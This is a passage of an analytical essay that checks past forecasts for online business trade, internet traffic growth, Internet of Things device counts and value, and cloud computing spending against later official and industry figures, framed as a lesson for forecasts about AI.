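Proving that forecasters suppress their own views would require an institution's private estimate of AI's effect that differs from the one it published at the time. The Federal Reserve releases its internal forecasts after five years, so the first that could show what its staff assumed about AI in 2026 will come out in about 2031.

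## What happened to the forecasts for the internet?

Most AI forecasts run to 2030 or later, but research firms, banks and economists made forecasts for the internet around 2000 whose target dates passed long ago. Most market researchers overestimated how many dollars of trade would move online, by a margin that depends on what counts as online trade. Economists made far more modest forecasts of how much the internet would raise productivity, and the evidence still does not show whether they were right.

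### Trillions of dollars in online trade

In January 2000 the technology research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide online trade between businesses would grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. According to the trade magazine Datamation, that was 7% of the $105 trillion in total sales expected for 2004. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Finally, a Conservative Forecast* quotes an IMF estimate of $31.74 trillion for world GDP in 1999. The sales figure is more than three times as large because adding up company revenues counts the same output repeatedly.

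Other forecasts of business-to-business e-commerce covered only the United States. Forrester, a research firm, predicted $2.7 trillion in 2004 (*eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*). Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected growth from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $4.8 trillion in 2004 (InternetNews, *B2B E-commerce Seen Growing*). Goldman Sachs had forecast about $1.5 trillion by 2004 (InternetNews, *B2B E-Commerce Market Predicted to Hit $1.5 Trillion by 2004*).

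BCG's figure is the highest partly because it includes electronic data interchange (EDI), in which firms' computers exchange orders and invoices in a standard format. Companies had used EDI over private networks for decades before the web existed. Forrester counted a sale only if the buyer placed the final order over the internet. Gartner counted EDI messages sent over the internet but not those on private networks.

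Press reports tended to ignore these differences. E-Commerce Times' *Forecasters Fuel Feeding Frenzy on B2B Projections* called Gartner's $7.29 trillion forecast "consistent with" other firms' forecasts for the United States alone. To make the comparison, the article extended BCG's and Forrester's earlier forecasts for 2003 by a year, to $3.7 trillion and $2.1 trillion. It did not mention that BCG's forecast, unlike Forrester's, included private networks.

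Gartner's 2004 forecast for North America, $2.84 trillion according to InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004*, was close to Forrester's $2.7 trillion. But the two firms' estimates for the then-current year, 2000, were far apart. Forrester put American online trade at $406 billion, in a table reprinted in the Dallas Fed's *B2B E-Commerce* (2001). Gartner expected $403 billion for the whole world. North America's share of that would have been about $160 billion to $250 billion, judging by the shares Gartner gave for 1999 and 2004.

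Forecasts that start far apart and end close together could be a sign of herding. The convergence could also be a coincidence, because Forrester modelled 13 supply chains for physical goods while Gartner counted services too. Most research firms also built their models on the same data, the 1997 US Economic Census, according to MediaPost's *Illusive Assumptions* (2001). The census gave them total sales, but they had to guess what share would move online.

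### Gartner's revision after the crash

Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and Gartner revised its forecast in 2001. ClickZ's *B2B E-Commerce* gives the original forecast year by year, and the law firm Pinsent Masons published the revised one.

| Year | Forecast of January 2000 | Figures of 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $403 billion | $433 billion (estimated outcome) | +7% |
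| 2001 | $953 billion | $919 billion | −4% |
| 2002 | $2.18 trillion | $1.9 trillion | −13% |
| 2003 | $3.95 trillion | $3.6 trillion | −9% |
| 2004 | $7.29 trillion | $6 trillion | −18% |

Gartner still expected trade to grow almost fourteenfold in four years. Most of the cut may have come from a weaker world economy. WEFA, the forecasting firm that supplied Gartner's sales data, expected the downturn to make world sales 16% smaller by 2005. If that reduction applied in full to 2004, total sales would be about $88 trillion. The revised forecast of $6 trillion would be 6.8% of that, compared with the 6.9% implied by the original forecast. Gartner predicted that firms would replace private EDI more slowly, but argued that hard times would push them to buy online to save money.

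The first year's result may have encouraged Gartner. E-Commerce Times' *B2B in 2000 Blossoms to $433B* reported that trade in 2000 had exceeded expectations "significantly". But the $433 billion was Gartner's own estimate, so the firm had measured the outcome of its own forecast.

### What the Census Bureau counted

The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats* gives the official American figures for 2004, based on surveys of about 127,000 businesses. Manufacturers took $996 billion of orders electronically and wholesalers took $825 billion, for a total of $1.82 trillion in online trade between businesses. The total includes electronic data interchange (EDI) on any network, not only the internet.

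Only wholesalers had to report EDI separately, and it accounted for 85% of their online sales, excluding manufacturers' own sales branches. If the same share applied to all $1.82 trillion, about $280 billion of trade took place without EDI, mostly on websites. The true internet total lies somewhere between those two figures, because the 85% includes EDI sent over the internet, which Gartner and Forrester would have counted. The Census Bureau concluded that this trade relied "overwhelmingly" on proprietary EDI systems, which suggests that the total was nearer the bottom of that range.

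| US trade between businesses, 2004 | Amount | EDI on private networks | As given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by BCG | $4.8 trillion | Included | InternetNews |
| Forecast by Forrester | $2.7 trillion | Excluded | Forrester |
| Forecast by Goldman Sachs | $1.5 trillion | Excluded | InternetNews |
| Outcome, all electronic orders | $1.82 trillion | Included | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Outcome, no EDI of any kind | About $0.28 trillion | Excluded | Calculated from Census Bureau shares |

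BCG's forecast is the easiest to judge because it uses nearly the same definition as the Census Bureau. It was 2.6 times the official figure, partly because the official surveys leave out industries such as mining, utilities and construction. BCG expected 40% of purchasing to be online, which implies total purchasing of $12 trillion. In the industries that the Census Bureau surveyed, the share was 20%. Applying that share to BCG's $12 trillion gives $2.4 trillion, so the forecast was about double what it should have been, even after allowing for the missing industries.

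Whether Forrester's forecast looks like a success or a failure depends almost entirely on whether the Census Bureau's total includes EDI. Without utilities and construction, the forecast is $2.29 trillion, which is 26% above the total with all EDI included but about eight times the total without it. The assessment of Goldman Sachs's $1.5 trillion forecast also depends on this choice, since it looks slightly low against the total with EDI but is more than five times the total without it.

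BCG's estimate for 2000 was roughly right, but its growth forecast was too high. The U.S. Census Bureau counted $990 billion of electronic orders that year, excluding manufacturers' sales branches, compared with BCG's $1.2 trillion. BCG expected the total to quadruple in four years, but by the official count it grew by about half.

The forecasters also expected much of the growth to come from online marketplaces, where many buyers and sellers meet. Forrester thought these would handle 53% of online trade by 2004, and Gartner thought 37%. By mid-2001, more than 100 of these marketplaces had closed, according to the Dallas Fed. In 2004, most of the growth in online trade between businesses still came from electronic data interchange (EDI). Firms were mostly expanding the private connections they already had with regular suppliers.

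With EDI included, American trade reached Forrester's $2.7 trillion in 2006, two years late. That year manufacturers took $1,568 billion of electronic orders and wholesalers $1,148 billion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Trade still fell far short of BCG's $4.8 trillion in 2007, when manufacturers' electronic orders came to $1,856 billion. To close the gap, wholesalers would have had to sell more than $2.9 trillion electronically that year, over two and a half times their 2006 total. Forrester and Gartner forecast trade over the internet alone, and the Census surveys can't be used to date when that trade reached the forecast levels because they did not separate it from EDI on private networks.

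### The incentives of market research firms

Observers suspected the research firms of exaggeration well before the crash. The OECD's *Measuring Electronic Commerce* (1997) noted that these firms were the only source of data on electronic commerce and would presumably sell more advice if the market was large. It therefore expected them to have an "inherent bias" towards high estimates of the market's size and growth. Many firms did not define electronic commerce or even name the region their figures covered. The OECD thought that experienced business customers could check such estimates against their own records, but that governments had nothing to check them against.

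Journalists were also sceptical. The Register's *Lies, damn lies and…E-commerce revenue predictions* (1998) mocked a Forrester forecast of $3.2 trillion for 2003. Two years later, the statistics company eMarketer noted that forecasts for worldwide e-commerce ranged from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. It advertised its own forecast of $1.255 trillion for 2003 as conservative, so a low forecast could attract attention too.

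The incentive to exaggerate does not explain every error. In 1995 the research firm Jupiter Communications forecast $3.1 billion of online sales to American consumers in 1998, and Forrester forecast $2.3 billion. The actual figure was more than $13 billion, according to a collection of internet predictions kept by Elon University. The firms seem to have underestimated a market that barely existed in 1995, even though they had the same incentives as in 2000, when they overestimated.

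An academic forecast for consumer sales did much better. ClickZ's *Consumer E-Commerce Growth Expectations May Be Unrealistic* reported that a New York University professor rejected predictions of tenfold growth. The professor expected sales to grow about 30% a year for one or two years after 2000, then 20% a year for one or two more. Two years of each would make sales in 2004 about 2.4 times those of 2000. In the official data, online retail sales grew 26.4% a year, to about 2.6 times their 2000 level. The professor had no market research to sell, but this is a single forecast, and it stands out partly because it turned out well.

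Economists without such a product also repeated the research firms' numbers. *Business-to-Business Electronic Commerce* (Lucking-Reiley and Spulber, 2000) quoted Jupiter's forecast that American online trade between businesses would reach $6.3 trillion by 2005. It also repeated an estimate that EDI handled $3 trillion of transactions in 2000, which came from an investment bank's report that credited the US Commerce Department. The Census Bureau, part of that department, counted less than half that amount in EDI and all other electronic transactions combined that year.

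### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

During the late 1990s, executives, officials and journalists repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. This was the most influential number of the period, but no data supported it, whereas research firms published a method with most of their forecasts.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Traffic growing at that rate increases 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six. At the end of 1994, the main US internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month, a reliable figure because the government still funded and measured the network. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that six years at that rate would have produced about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Spread over 500 million users, a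 generous estimate, that is 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most people at the time had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

The claim had once been true. Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, estimated that American internet traffic grew from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 3.7 months. It then roughly doubled each year, reaching 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month by December 2000. Had it doubled every 100 days from December 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month, more than 1,000 times the estimated total.

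Nobody could easily disprove the claim, because the public measurements had stopped. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, said there had been no real data since 1995, when the government network closed. The private companies that took over mostly didn't publish their statistics. Odlyzko therefore estimated total American traffic from indirect evidence, and for some years his highest estimate is almost twice his lowest. He had exact records for a few networks, such as the link between the Swiss university network and the United States, where traffic grew 88% a year from 1996 to 2001. When the link's operators tripled its capacity in late 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly.

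Part of the confusion came from mixing up traffic and capacity. In a message archived by NANOG (2000), an association of network operators, a specialist admitted adding to the confusion. The specialist explained that traffic rarely doubled faster than every seven months, but that networks had to double their capacity every three or four months to keep up. Odlyzko showed that capacity could not have grown that fast for long either. Six years of such growth would have required more than 600,000 of the fastest links then common between the American coasts, far more than the existing fibre could carry.

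In *off-topic*, a 2010 message to network operators, Odlyzko connected the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days with UUNet, a large internet carrier, and its owner, the telephone company WorldCom. By 2000 the claim had spread well beyond the two companies. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, wrote in a book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that the doubling proved the country could not possibly lay enough fibre to meet demand.

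Investors who believed this had good reason to finance more fibre. Odlyzko thought the claim had "surely" helped to inflate the prices of optical networking shares and perhaps of technology shares in general. In *Internet growth myths*, he concluded that traffic would take a long time to fill the glut of fibre. He did not measure how much investment the claim caused, and cheap capital would have financed some excess fibre without it. But a company that planned for 16-fold growth and got twofold growth would have had eight times the capacity it needed after one year.

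Analysts also borrowed the correct number. J.P. Morgan and McKinsey concluded in a joint study that traffic was growing by close to 100% a year, but they relied partly on Odlyzko's work, so they did not independently confirm his estimate. The consulting firm RHK put the growth at 200%, still far below the 700% to 1,500% that the popular claim implied.

### What economists expected for productivity

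The trillions in the market forecasts were the value of orders placed online, most of which firms would have placed anyway. The economy gains only what the internet saves on each order. MasterCard, for example, estimated that its cost of processing a purchase order had fallen from $125 to $40. An online order for $10,000 therefore adds $10,000 to the market but saves $85, or less than 1%. This is why economists who forecast the internet's effect on productivity estimated gains of tenths of a percentage point a year.

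Martin Brookes and Zaki Wahhaj, economists at Goldman Sachs, published one such forecast in February 2000. They collected estimates of how much firms in each industry could save by buying their inputs online, which ranged from 2% for coal to as much as 39% for electronic components. They then used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace the lower prices through the economy. According to the Dallas Fed, they forecast 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years and GDP that would eventually be 4.4% higher. Ten years of that extra growth adds about 2%, so more than half of the gain would have come after 2010. *The Economic Effects of Business to Business Internet Activity* (Brookes and Wahhaj, 2001), a journal version of the forecast, put the long-run gain at about 5% for the major industrialised economies.

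Robert Litan and Alice Rivlin of the Brookings Institution instead asked specialists to study eight parts of the economy, including health care, trucking and car manufacturing. In the version the Dallas Fed quotes, they expected annual savings of $100 billion to $230 billion, which would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for five years. Their book raised this slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.5 points, according to Sullivan's Reuters report, *Internet will boost productivity growth*. Rivlin and Litan (2001) cautioned in their own summary, *The Economy and the Internet*, that it was too soon for even a serious guess at the total.

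They also warned against treating every price cut as a productivity gain, a mistake that affects forecasts like the Goldman Sachs one. If online competition forces a supplier to accept a lower profit, the buyer pays less but nobody produces more per hour. Any part of the projected price cuts that came from lower profits would move income between firms without raising productivity.

The third forecast came from "Net Impact", a survey of more than 2,000 managers. Researchers from Momentum Research Group, Brookings and the University of California, Berkeley, asked them what internet systems had saved and would save their organisations. According to Cisco's *Internet Business Solutions Expected to Account for 40 Percent of U.S. Productivity* (2001), past and expected savings came to $528 billion, of which firms had achieved only $155 billion. The researchers converted the total to 0.36 percentage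 points of productivity growth a year from 2001 to 2011. Cisco, which makes internet equipment, sponsored the study.

The three forecasts are close together, at 0.2 to 0.5 points, but at least two of them are not independent. Litan commented on the Net Impact results in Cisco's announcement, and his institution took part in the research. For manufacturing, he and Rivlin used an estimate by Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School, who started from Cisco's own claim to have saved more than 5% of its costs and assumed that other manufacturers would save 1% to 2%.

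### The productivity boom and the slowdown

American productivity growth changed far more than any of these forecasts implied. Rivlin and Litan put it at about 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% afterwards, and noted that virtually nobody had predicted the acceleration. CBO and the White House budget office expected growth to slow to about 2% by 2010, while optimists expected the boom to continue. The boom lasted until about 2004. Growth then weakened, and averaged only 1% a year from 2008 to 2017 in the figures Aghion and Bunel use.

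The boom does not prove the internet forecasts right. Business spending on computers alone added 0.46 percentage points a year to growth in the late 1990s, more than five times its earlier contribution, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). Online trade was still too small to have had much effect, as Rivlin and Litan acknowledged. They were forecasting a further gain, most of which would have come after 2001.

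The productivity slowdown doesn't prove the forecasts wrong either. A firm that moves its purchasing online cuts its costs once, and its productivity grows faster only while it makes the change. If the internet raised output per hour by 2% between 2001 and 2006, annual growth would have been 0.4 points higher in those years and then fallen back, even though the economy kept the gain. A contribution of that size is also hard to detect when productivity growth rose by about 1.6 points in the 1990s and later fell by more than that.

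The main obstacle, as Rivlin and Litan had already noted, is that nobody knows how productive firms would have been without the internet. Later research has measured only parts of the effect. NBER's *The Internet, Wages, and Consumer Welfare* (2009) summarises an estimate that broadband created $8.3 billion to $10.6 billion of new GDP in 2006. That is about a tenth of the lowest annual saving Litan and Rivlin had expected by then, but it covers only the switch from slow connections to fast ones, not what firms already did over slow ones. Corrado and van Ark add, in *The Internet and productivity*, that the usual methods of growth accounting do not fully capture the internet's effects once the investment boom is over. The forecast of 0.2 to 0.4 points a year therefore remains untested more than twenty years later.

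## What happened to the forecasts for the Internet of Things?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of machines, sensors and appliances that connect to a network, such as smart electricity meters, fitness trackers and monitored factory equipment. Around 2010, network equipment companies began to forecast how many connected devices there would be in 2020. Most of the well-known forecasts were about double the actual number. One figure became far better known than the rest, as happened with the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days.

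### Fifty billion devices

Ericsson, a Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, had begun using the figure of 50 billion connected devices by the time it issued *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* in February 2010. In April its chief executive, Hans Vestberg, told shareholders about the company's "vision of 50 billion connections by 2020", according to Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010).

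Ericsson explained the number in a 2011 white paper, *More than 50 billion connected devices*. It expected 3 billion people to have enough money to buy information around the clock, and people in mature markets to have 5 to 10 connected devices each. It also expected 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion electricity, gas and water meters. Even if all 3 billion people owned 5 to 10 devices, and every vehicle and meter were connected, the total would be 19.5 to 34.5 billion. At least 15 billion more devices would have had to come from elsewhere, and Ericsson's list has no estimate for them.

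Cisco's chief futurist published the same figure in April 2011. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, forecast 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020, with phones and computers included. He started from 500 million connected devices in 2003 and a finding by researchers in China, who had studied internet routing data, that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. Seven years of growth at that rate gives

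500 million × 2^(7 ÷ 5.32) = 1.2 billion devices in 2010

Evans's stated method gives a starting count of about 1.2 billion connected devices, but he published 12.5 billion and attributed that number to the spread of smartphones and tablets. At the same doubling rate, 12.5 billion grows to 24 billion in 2015 and 46 billion in 2020, close to his forecasts, while 1.2 billion grows to only 4.6 billion in 2020. His forecast of 50 billion therefore depends on the higher starting count.

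Cisco also forecast the number of devices in its regular projections of network traffic. *Global Internet Traffic Projected to Quadruple by 2015* (2011) appeared less than two months after Evans's paper and projected just over 15 billion devices in 2015, compared with Evans's 25 billion. Cisco (2016) later counted 16.3 billion for that year, so the traffic projection had been about 8% too low and Evans's forecast 53% too high.

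### Counting the devices of 2020

Evans counted phones and computers, but many later forecasters did not. Gartner (2014) excluded PCs, tablets and smartphones, and McKinsey's *The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021) left out devices that mainly receive deliberate human input. Excluding phones and computers removes almost half of the connected devices in IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020), which put the 2020 total at 21.7 billion with them and 11.7 billion without.

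Other counts for that year are lower. The lowest, from ABI Research, is 6.6 billion IoT devices, 840 million of which used mobile networks. But ABI described those 840 million as just under 8% of the total, which would imply about 10.5 billion devices, so the 6.6 billion figure may be a mistake.

Analysts estimate the number of connected devices indirectly, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016). They add up manufacturers' sales, subtract the devices that owners have probably thrown away and estimate how many of the rest are connected. An analyst at the research firm IHS Markit told the magazine that owners switch on about 90% of phones and similar devices, but may connect only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars.

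Such guesses can produce very different totals. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2018* (2018) put the number of IoT devices in 2018 at 7 billion, while IHS Markit's *Number of Connected IoT Devices to Top 31 Billion in 2018* (2018) gave more than four times as many. IHS Markit had earlier forecast 30.7 billion for 2020, a level its own later count passed in 2018.

The table compares each forecast for 2020 with two counts. For forecasts that include phones and computers, it adds to ABI's count the 10 billion such devices that IoT Analytics found.

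| Forecaster and date | Forecast for 2020 | Phones and computers | Multiple of IoT Analytics' count | Multiple of ABI's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, 2010, and Evans, 2011 | 50 billion | Included | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| ABI Research, August 2014 | 40.9 billion | Included | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| ABI Research, August 2014 | 27.8 billion | Excluded | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Gartner, March 2014 | 26 billion | Excluded | 2.2 | 3.9 |
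| Gartner, November 2014 | 25 billion | Excluded | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Gartner, November 2015 | 20.8 billion | Excluded | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Cisco, June 2016 | 26.3 billion | Included | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gartner, February 2017 | 20.4 billion | Excluded | 1.7 | 3.1 |

ABI's second figure comes from *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014), which forecast that phones, PCs and other "hub" devices would make up 32% of the total. ABI counted only wireless devices, so its forecast was further off than the table suggests.

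The table leaves out the largest forecast, IBM's 2012 prediction of a trillion connected devices by 2015, which was about 60 times the 16.3 billion Cisco counted. It also leaves out one of the smallest. In late 2011, Machina Research forecast 12 billion devices for 2020, according to *The Internet of Things Myth part 1* (Hatton, 2020). If that excluded phones and computers, it almost exactly matched IoT Analytics' count. Hatton founded Machina, so he had a reason to recall this forecast, but it shows that a realistic estimate was possible nine years ahead.

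Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) and IoT Analytics' *State of Enterprise IoT* (2026) both report about 21 billion IoT devices at the end of 2025, so Gartner's last two forecasts came true about five years late. IoT Analytics expects 39 billion in 2030, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). If the number of phones and computers stays near 10 billion, the total number of connected devices will reach 50 billion around 2030, ten years later than Ericsson and Cisco forecast.

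### Why growth fell short

Gartner's errors came largely from assuming that growth would speed up. In November 2014, it expected the number of devices to grow 30% in the following year, but its forecast of 25 billion required 39% a year for the five years after that. In November 2015, it again expected 30% for the next year, but its forecast of 20.8 billion required 34% a year after that. In its last forecast, Gartner (2017) expected 31% growth in 2017 and 35% a year afterwards.

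Growth slowed instead. Gartner (2019) estimated that the number of devices used by businesses and in vehicles had grown 21.5% in 2019 and would grow 21% in 2020, to 5.8 billion. In 2017, it had forecast about 7.6 billion business devices for 2020. The 2019 forecast was 23% lower, though the categories may not match exactly.

Hatton blames the assumption that everything would and should be connected. Manufacturers showed connected wine bottles, dental floss and toasters at trade fairs, but few buyers would pay extra for them. People also replace lighting and music systems much less often than phones, so connected versions spread slowly even when they are useful. Some makers stopped supporting their products, leaving garage doors or lights that no longer worked, and this put off some buyers. Reports of hacked cars and home cameras put off others.

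Government rules also produced fewer devices than expected. Ericsson's white paper had cited a requirement for smart meters in the European Union and another for automatic emergency calling in new cars. By 2020, Hatton writes, smart meters were 200 million short of the original mandates, and delays to emergency calling had reduced the number of devices by up to 100 million more. Together these account for only about 1% of the 28 billion gap between Ericsson's forecast and the actual number of devices.

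### Ericsson's defence

In January 2020, the journalist Steve Rogerson asked Ericsson and Cisco about their forecasts (Rogerson, 2020, *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?*). Cisco did not reply. Stephen Carson, Ericsson's strategic marketing manager, said that the 50 billion figure had been a vision, not a prediction, and that the company had made real predictions only since 2015. He put the total at the time at nearly 23 billion, including phones.

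Ericsson called its figure of 50 billion connected devices a "vision" from the start, but it also gave a date and supporting arithmetic. In February 2011 the company said that 50 billion was within reach and might be exceeded, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson Raises Target* (2011). A year later Vestberg said it could happen faster than expected, as The Nation's *Ericsson keynote at Mobile World Congress offers business and technology innovation* (2012) reports. An investor or customer who heard those statements could reasonably have treated the number as a forecast.

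Carson also said that the vision assumed about ten devices for nearly everyone, and that this proved wrong in Africa and other poorer regions. But the white paper projected 5 to 10 devices only for better-off customers in mature markets. Ten devices for each of the 6.8 billion people alive in 2010 would already have made 68 billion.

His claim that the later predictions were "basically right" is better supported. Ericsson (2015) forecast about 28 billion devices of all kinds by 2021. Reaching that from Carson's 23 billion required growth of about 10% a year, which is plausible. By IoT Analytics' lower count, the forecast was about a quarter too high.

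### Did the forecasters herd?

The best evidence of herding is that Cisco published the same number as Ericsson a year later. Cisco's house forecast for 2015 was also far below Evans's, so the headline number was probably not the company's best estimate. But Evans credited the number to his own group at Cisco, and both companies sell network equipment, so each had its own reason to prefer a high figure. Rogerson's suggestion that Cisco might have asked Ericsson was a joke and isn't evidence of copying.

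Much of the repetition came from people who were not making forecasts. IEEE Spectrum noted in 2016 that the 50 billion figure was still widely cited, although Evans had lowered his expectation to 30 billion by then. Evans told the magazine that people "tend to latch onto numbers that seem really hard to fathom". Machina's forecast of 12 billion was far more accurate but received much less attention.

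Much of the range in forecasts for 2020, from 12 billion to 50 billion devices, comes from differences in definition, so it is weaker evidence against herding than it seems. Without phones and computers, ABI forecast 27.8 billion and Gartner 26 billion, only 7% apart, and in 2016 the research firm IDC forecast 28.1 billion. The forecasts may be similar because many firms start from the same kind of sales data. Averaging the three would not have helped a reader, because all of them were more than double the actual number.

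Most forecasters also lowered their figures as 2020 approached, as they should have if they were learning from the data. Gartner did so four times in a row, counting the partial figure from 2019. Repeated cuts can be a sign of anchoring, but Gartner may simply have kept expecting the acceleration to begin the following year.

Revisions can also make forecasts less accurate. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025, which was almost exactly right. In 2020 it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, citing fast growth in China, home devices and new low-power networks. The new forecast was 46% too high. Reviewing its record in October 2025, the company pointed out that the outcome was only about 400 million below its 2018 forecast, but did not mention the 2020 one.

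Forecasts for 2035 are again close to 50 billion connected devices, this time excluding phones and computers. Transforma Insights expects 48 billion, IoT Analytics more than 50 billion, and GSMA Intelligence's *IoT market outlook to 2035* (2026) 52.9 billion. The forecasts may agree because analysts have better data than they did in 2010, or because they all tend to extrapolate the same trend.

### McKinsey checks its own forecast

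The number of devices is a poor measure of their economic value, since a connected toaster counts as much as a sensor that prevents a factory shutdown. In 2015 McKinsey estimated that the IoT could create between $3.9 trillion and $11.1 trillion of value in 2025. For each of more than a hundred uses, McKinsey estimated how many potential users would adopt it, how much it would improve costs or revenue, and how large the affected activity was. The total includes consumer surplus, so it is not a contribution to GDP, and McKinsey did not adjust it for risk.

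Six years later, Chui and colleagues at McKinsey took the unusual step of revisiting the 2015 estimate with the same method and publishing how far it had missed.

| Value of the IoT | Estimated in 2015 | Estimated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses, 2020 | $1.1–3.6 trillion | $0.74–1.6 trillion |
| All uses, 2025 | $3.9–11.1 trillion | $2.8–6.3 trillion |
| Factories, 2025 | $1.2–3.7 trillion | $0.69–1.75 trillion |
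| Homes, 2025 | $0.20–0.35 trillion | $0.28–0.52 trillion |

The summary of McKinsey's report puts the value captured in 2020 at $1.6 trillion, "in the lower end" of the 2015 scenarios, but that figure is the top of the report's new range. The middle of the new range is $1.17 trillion, half the middle of the 2015 range and barely above the bottom of it. Elsewhere, the report gives $1.3 trillion for 2020. McKinsey's online summary, *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030* (2021), repeats that passage but gives $1.6 trillion.

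Chui and colleagues attribute three-quarters of the cut in the upper estimate for 2025 to slower adoption and the rest to smaller gains from each use. Changes in outside conditions, such as oil prices and economic growth, made little difference. Factories account for about 40% of the cut, because 70% of manufacturers had not managed to move beyond trial projects. Homes did better than expected, partly because the share of households in rich countries with devices such as robot vacuum cleaners rose from 3% to 10%.

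The technology generally did not hold companies back. Many treated the IoT as a project for the IT department and did not change how people worked. Devices from different makers often could not exchange data, so almost every large installation needed slow, expensive custom work. Concerns about hacking and privacy caused further delay.

The review is a limited test of the forecast because McKinsey's experts judged how much value companies had captured, and nobody measured it independently. McKinsey also advises companies on the IoT, and its IoT practice had served more than 350 large clients, so it had an interest in concluding that the opportunity was late rather than small. McKinsey's new range for 2030 is $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, slightly above its original range for 2025. The value of the IoT would have to grow about 23% a year for a decade to reach the top of the new range.

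## What happened to the forecasts for cloud computing?

A company that uses cloud computing rents software or computing power over a network instead of buying its own. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute, gives the usual definition: on-demand access to a shared pool of resources, such as servers, storage and applications, which customers can obtain quickly and with little effort. It distinguishes three service models. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished program, such as a customer database that staff open in a web browser. Platform as a service (PaaS) gives programmers the tools to build and run their own applications. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) supplies processing power and storage, and customers install the rest themselves.

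Most forecasts of online trade and connected devices were too high, but the record for cloud spending is mixed. Some cloud forecasts were too high, several were nearly right, and the one that looked furthest ahead was much too low.

### When advertising counted as cloud computing

In 2008 the investment bank Merrill Lynch put the cloud computing opportunity in 2011 at $160 billion, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Computing and Middleware Market Size*. Business software made up $95 billion of this and online advertising $65 billion. Hamilton (2008), in *'Cloud computing' seen as next wave for technology investors*, called the total an "addressable market opportunity", meaning the sales available if every suitable customer bought, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of actual spending. Another Merrill Lynch report, summarised in The BLN's *Merrill Lynch unveil 'Cloud Dozen'*,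 put the existing market at only $8 billion.

Gartner also counted advertising as cloud computing, on the grounds that Google had created a new way to deliver services online. Information Age's *Cloud computing spending leaps 21%* reports that, by Gartner's count, advertising brought in $28 billion in 2008, or 60% of the cloud market, while infrastructure services brought in $2.5 billion. Gartner expected advertising's share to fall only to 51% over the next few years, according to Channel Insider. Its 2009 forecast of $150.1 billion for 2013 was therefore largely a forecast of advertising revenue, which few people would now count as cloud computing.

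A year later, Gartner (2010) forecast $148.8 billion for 2014. It also expected firms to spend $112 billion on software, platform and infrastructure services over five years. If the whole market grew steadily from $68.3 billion in 2010 to the 2014 forecast, total spending would be about $520 billion over the five years, and these three main types of service would make up about a fifth of it.

IDC used a narrower definition than Gartner, counting only five categories of IT spending. IDC (2008) forecast $42 billion for 2012, and in September 2012 the firm put that year's spending at more than $40 billion. Gartner's figure for the same year was $111 billion, 48% of it from advertising, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion*. Gartner's figure was almost three times IDC's, mostly because the two firms counted different things.

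Gartner removed advertising from its cloud forecasts in 2017 (Gartner, 2018), so totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Its October 2017 forecast of $411.4 billion for 2020 still included $151.1 billion of advertising (Gartner, 2017). Without advertising, the forecast was $260.3 billion, 4% below the $270.0 billion that Gartner (2021) gave for 2020. Comparing the full forecast with that figure makes it look 52% too high.

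Gartner also seems to have stopped updating the advertising figures before it dropped them. Gartner (2016) expected $90.3 billion of cloud advertising in 2016. Gartner (2017), released in February, repeats that number, as does the October 2017 release. The advertising forecasts for every year to 2020 are also the same in both 2017 releases, although Gartner revised most of its other figures in between. More than a third of the October total for 2020 was therefore unchanged since February.

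### How close the forecasts came

Forrester's *Sizing The Cloud* (2011) contains the longest forecast and describes itself as the "first serious attempt" to size the market over ten years. Its total for 2020, about $241 billion, includes private clouds, which serve a single organisation. Public cloud services, the part closest to what Gartner counts, account for $159.3 billion in the breakdown that Datamation reprints.

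The table divides each forecast by a later figure, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. All the Gartner figures for 2016 onwards exclude advertising. Besides the releases already mentioned, the table uses Gartner (2018) and Gartner (2019) for forecasts and Gartner (2022) for spending in 2021.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Amount | Later figure | Ratio | As given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
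| Merrill Lynch, 2008 | 2011 | $160 billion | Below $111 billion | Above 1.4 | Microsoft |
| IDC, 2008 | 2012 | $42 billion | Just over $40 billion | About 1.0 | IDC |
| Gartner, 2009 | 2013 | $150.1 billion | $131 billion | 1.15 | Information Age |
| Gartner, 2010 | 2014 | $148.8 billion | About $151 billion | 0.98 | Gartner |
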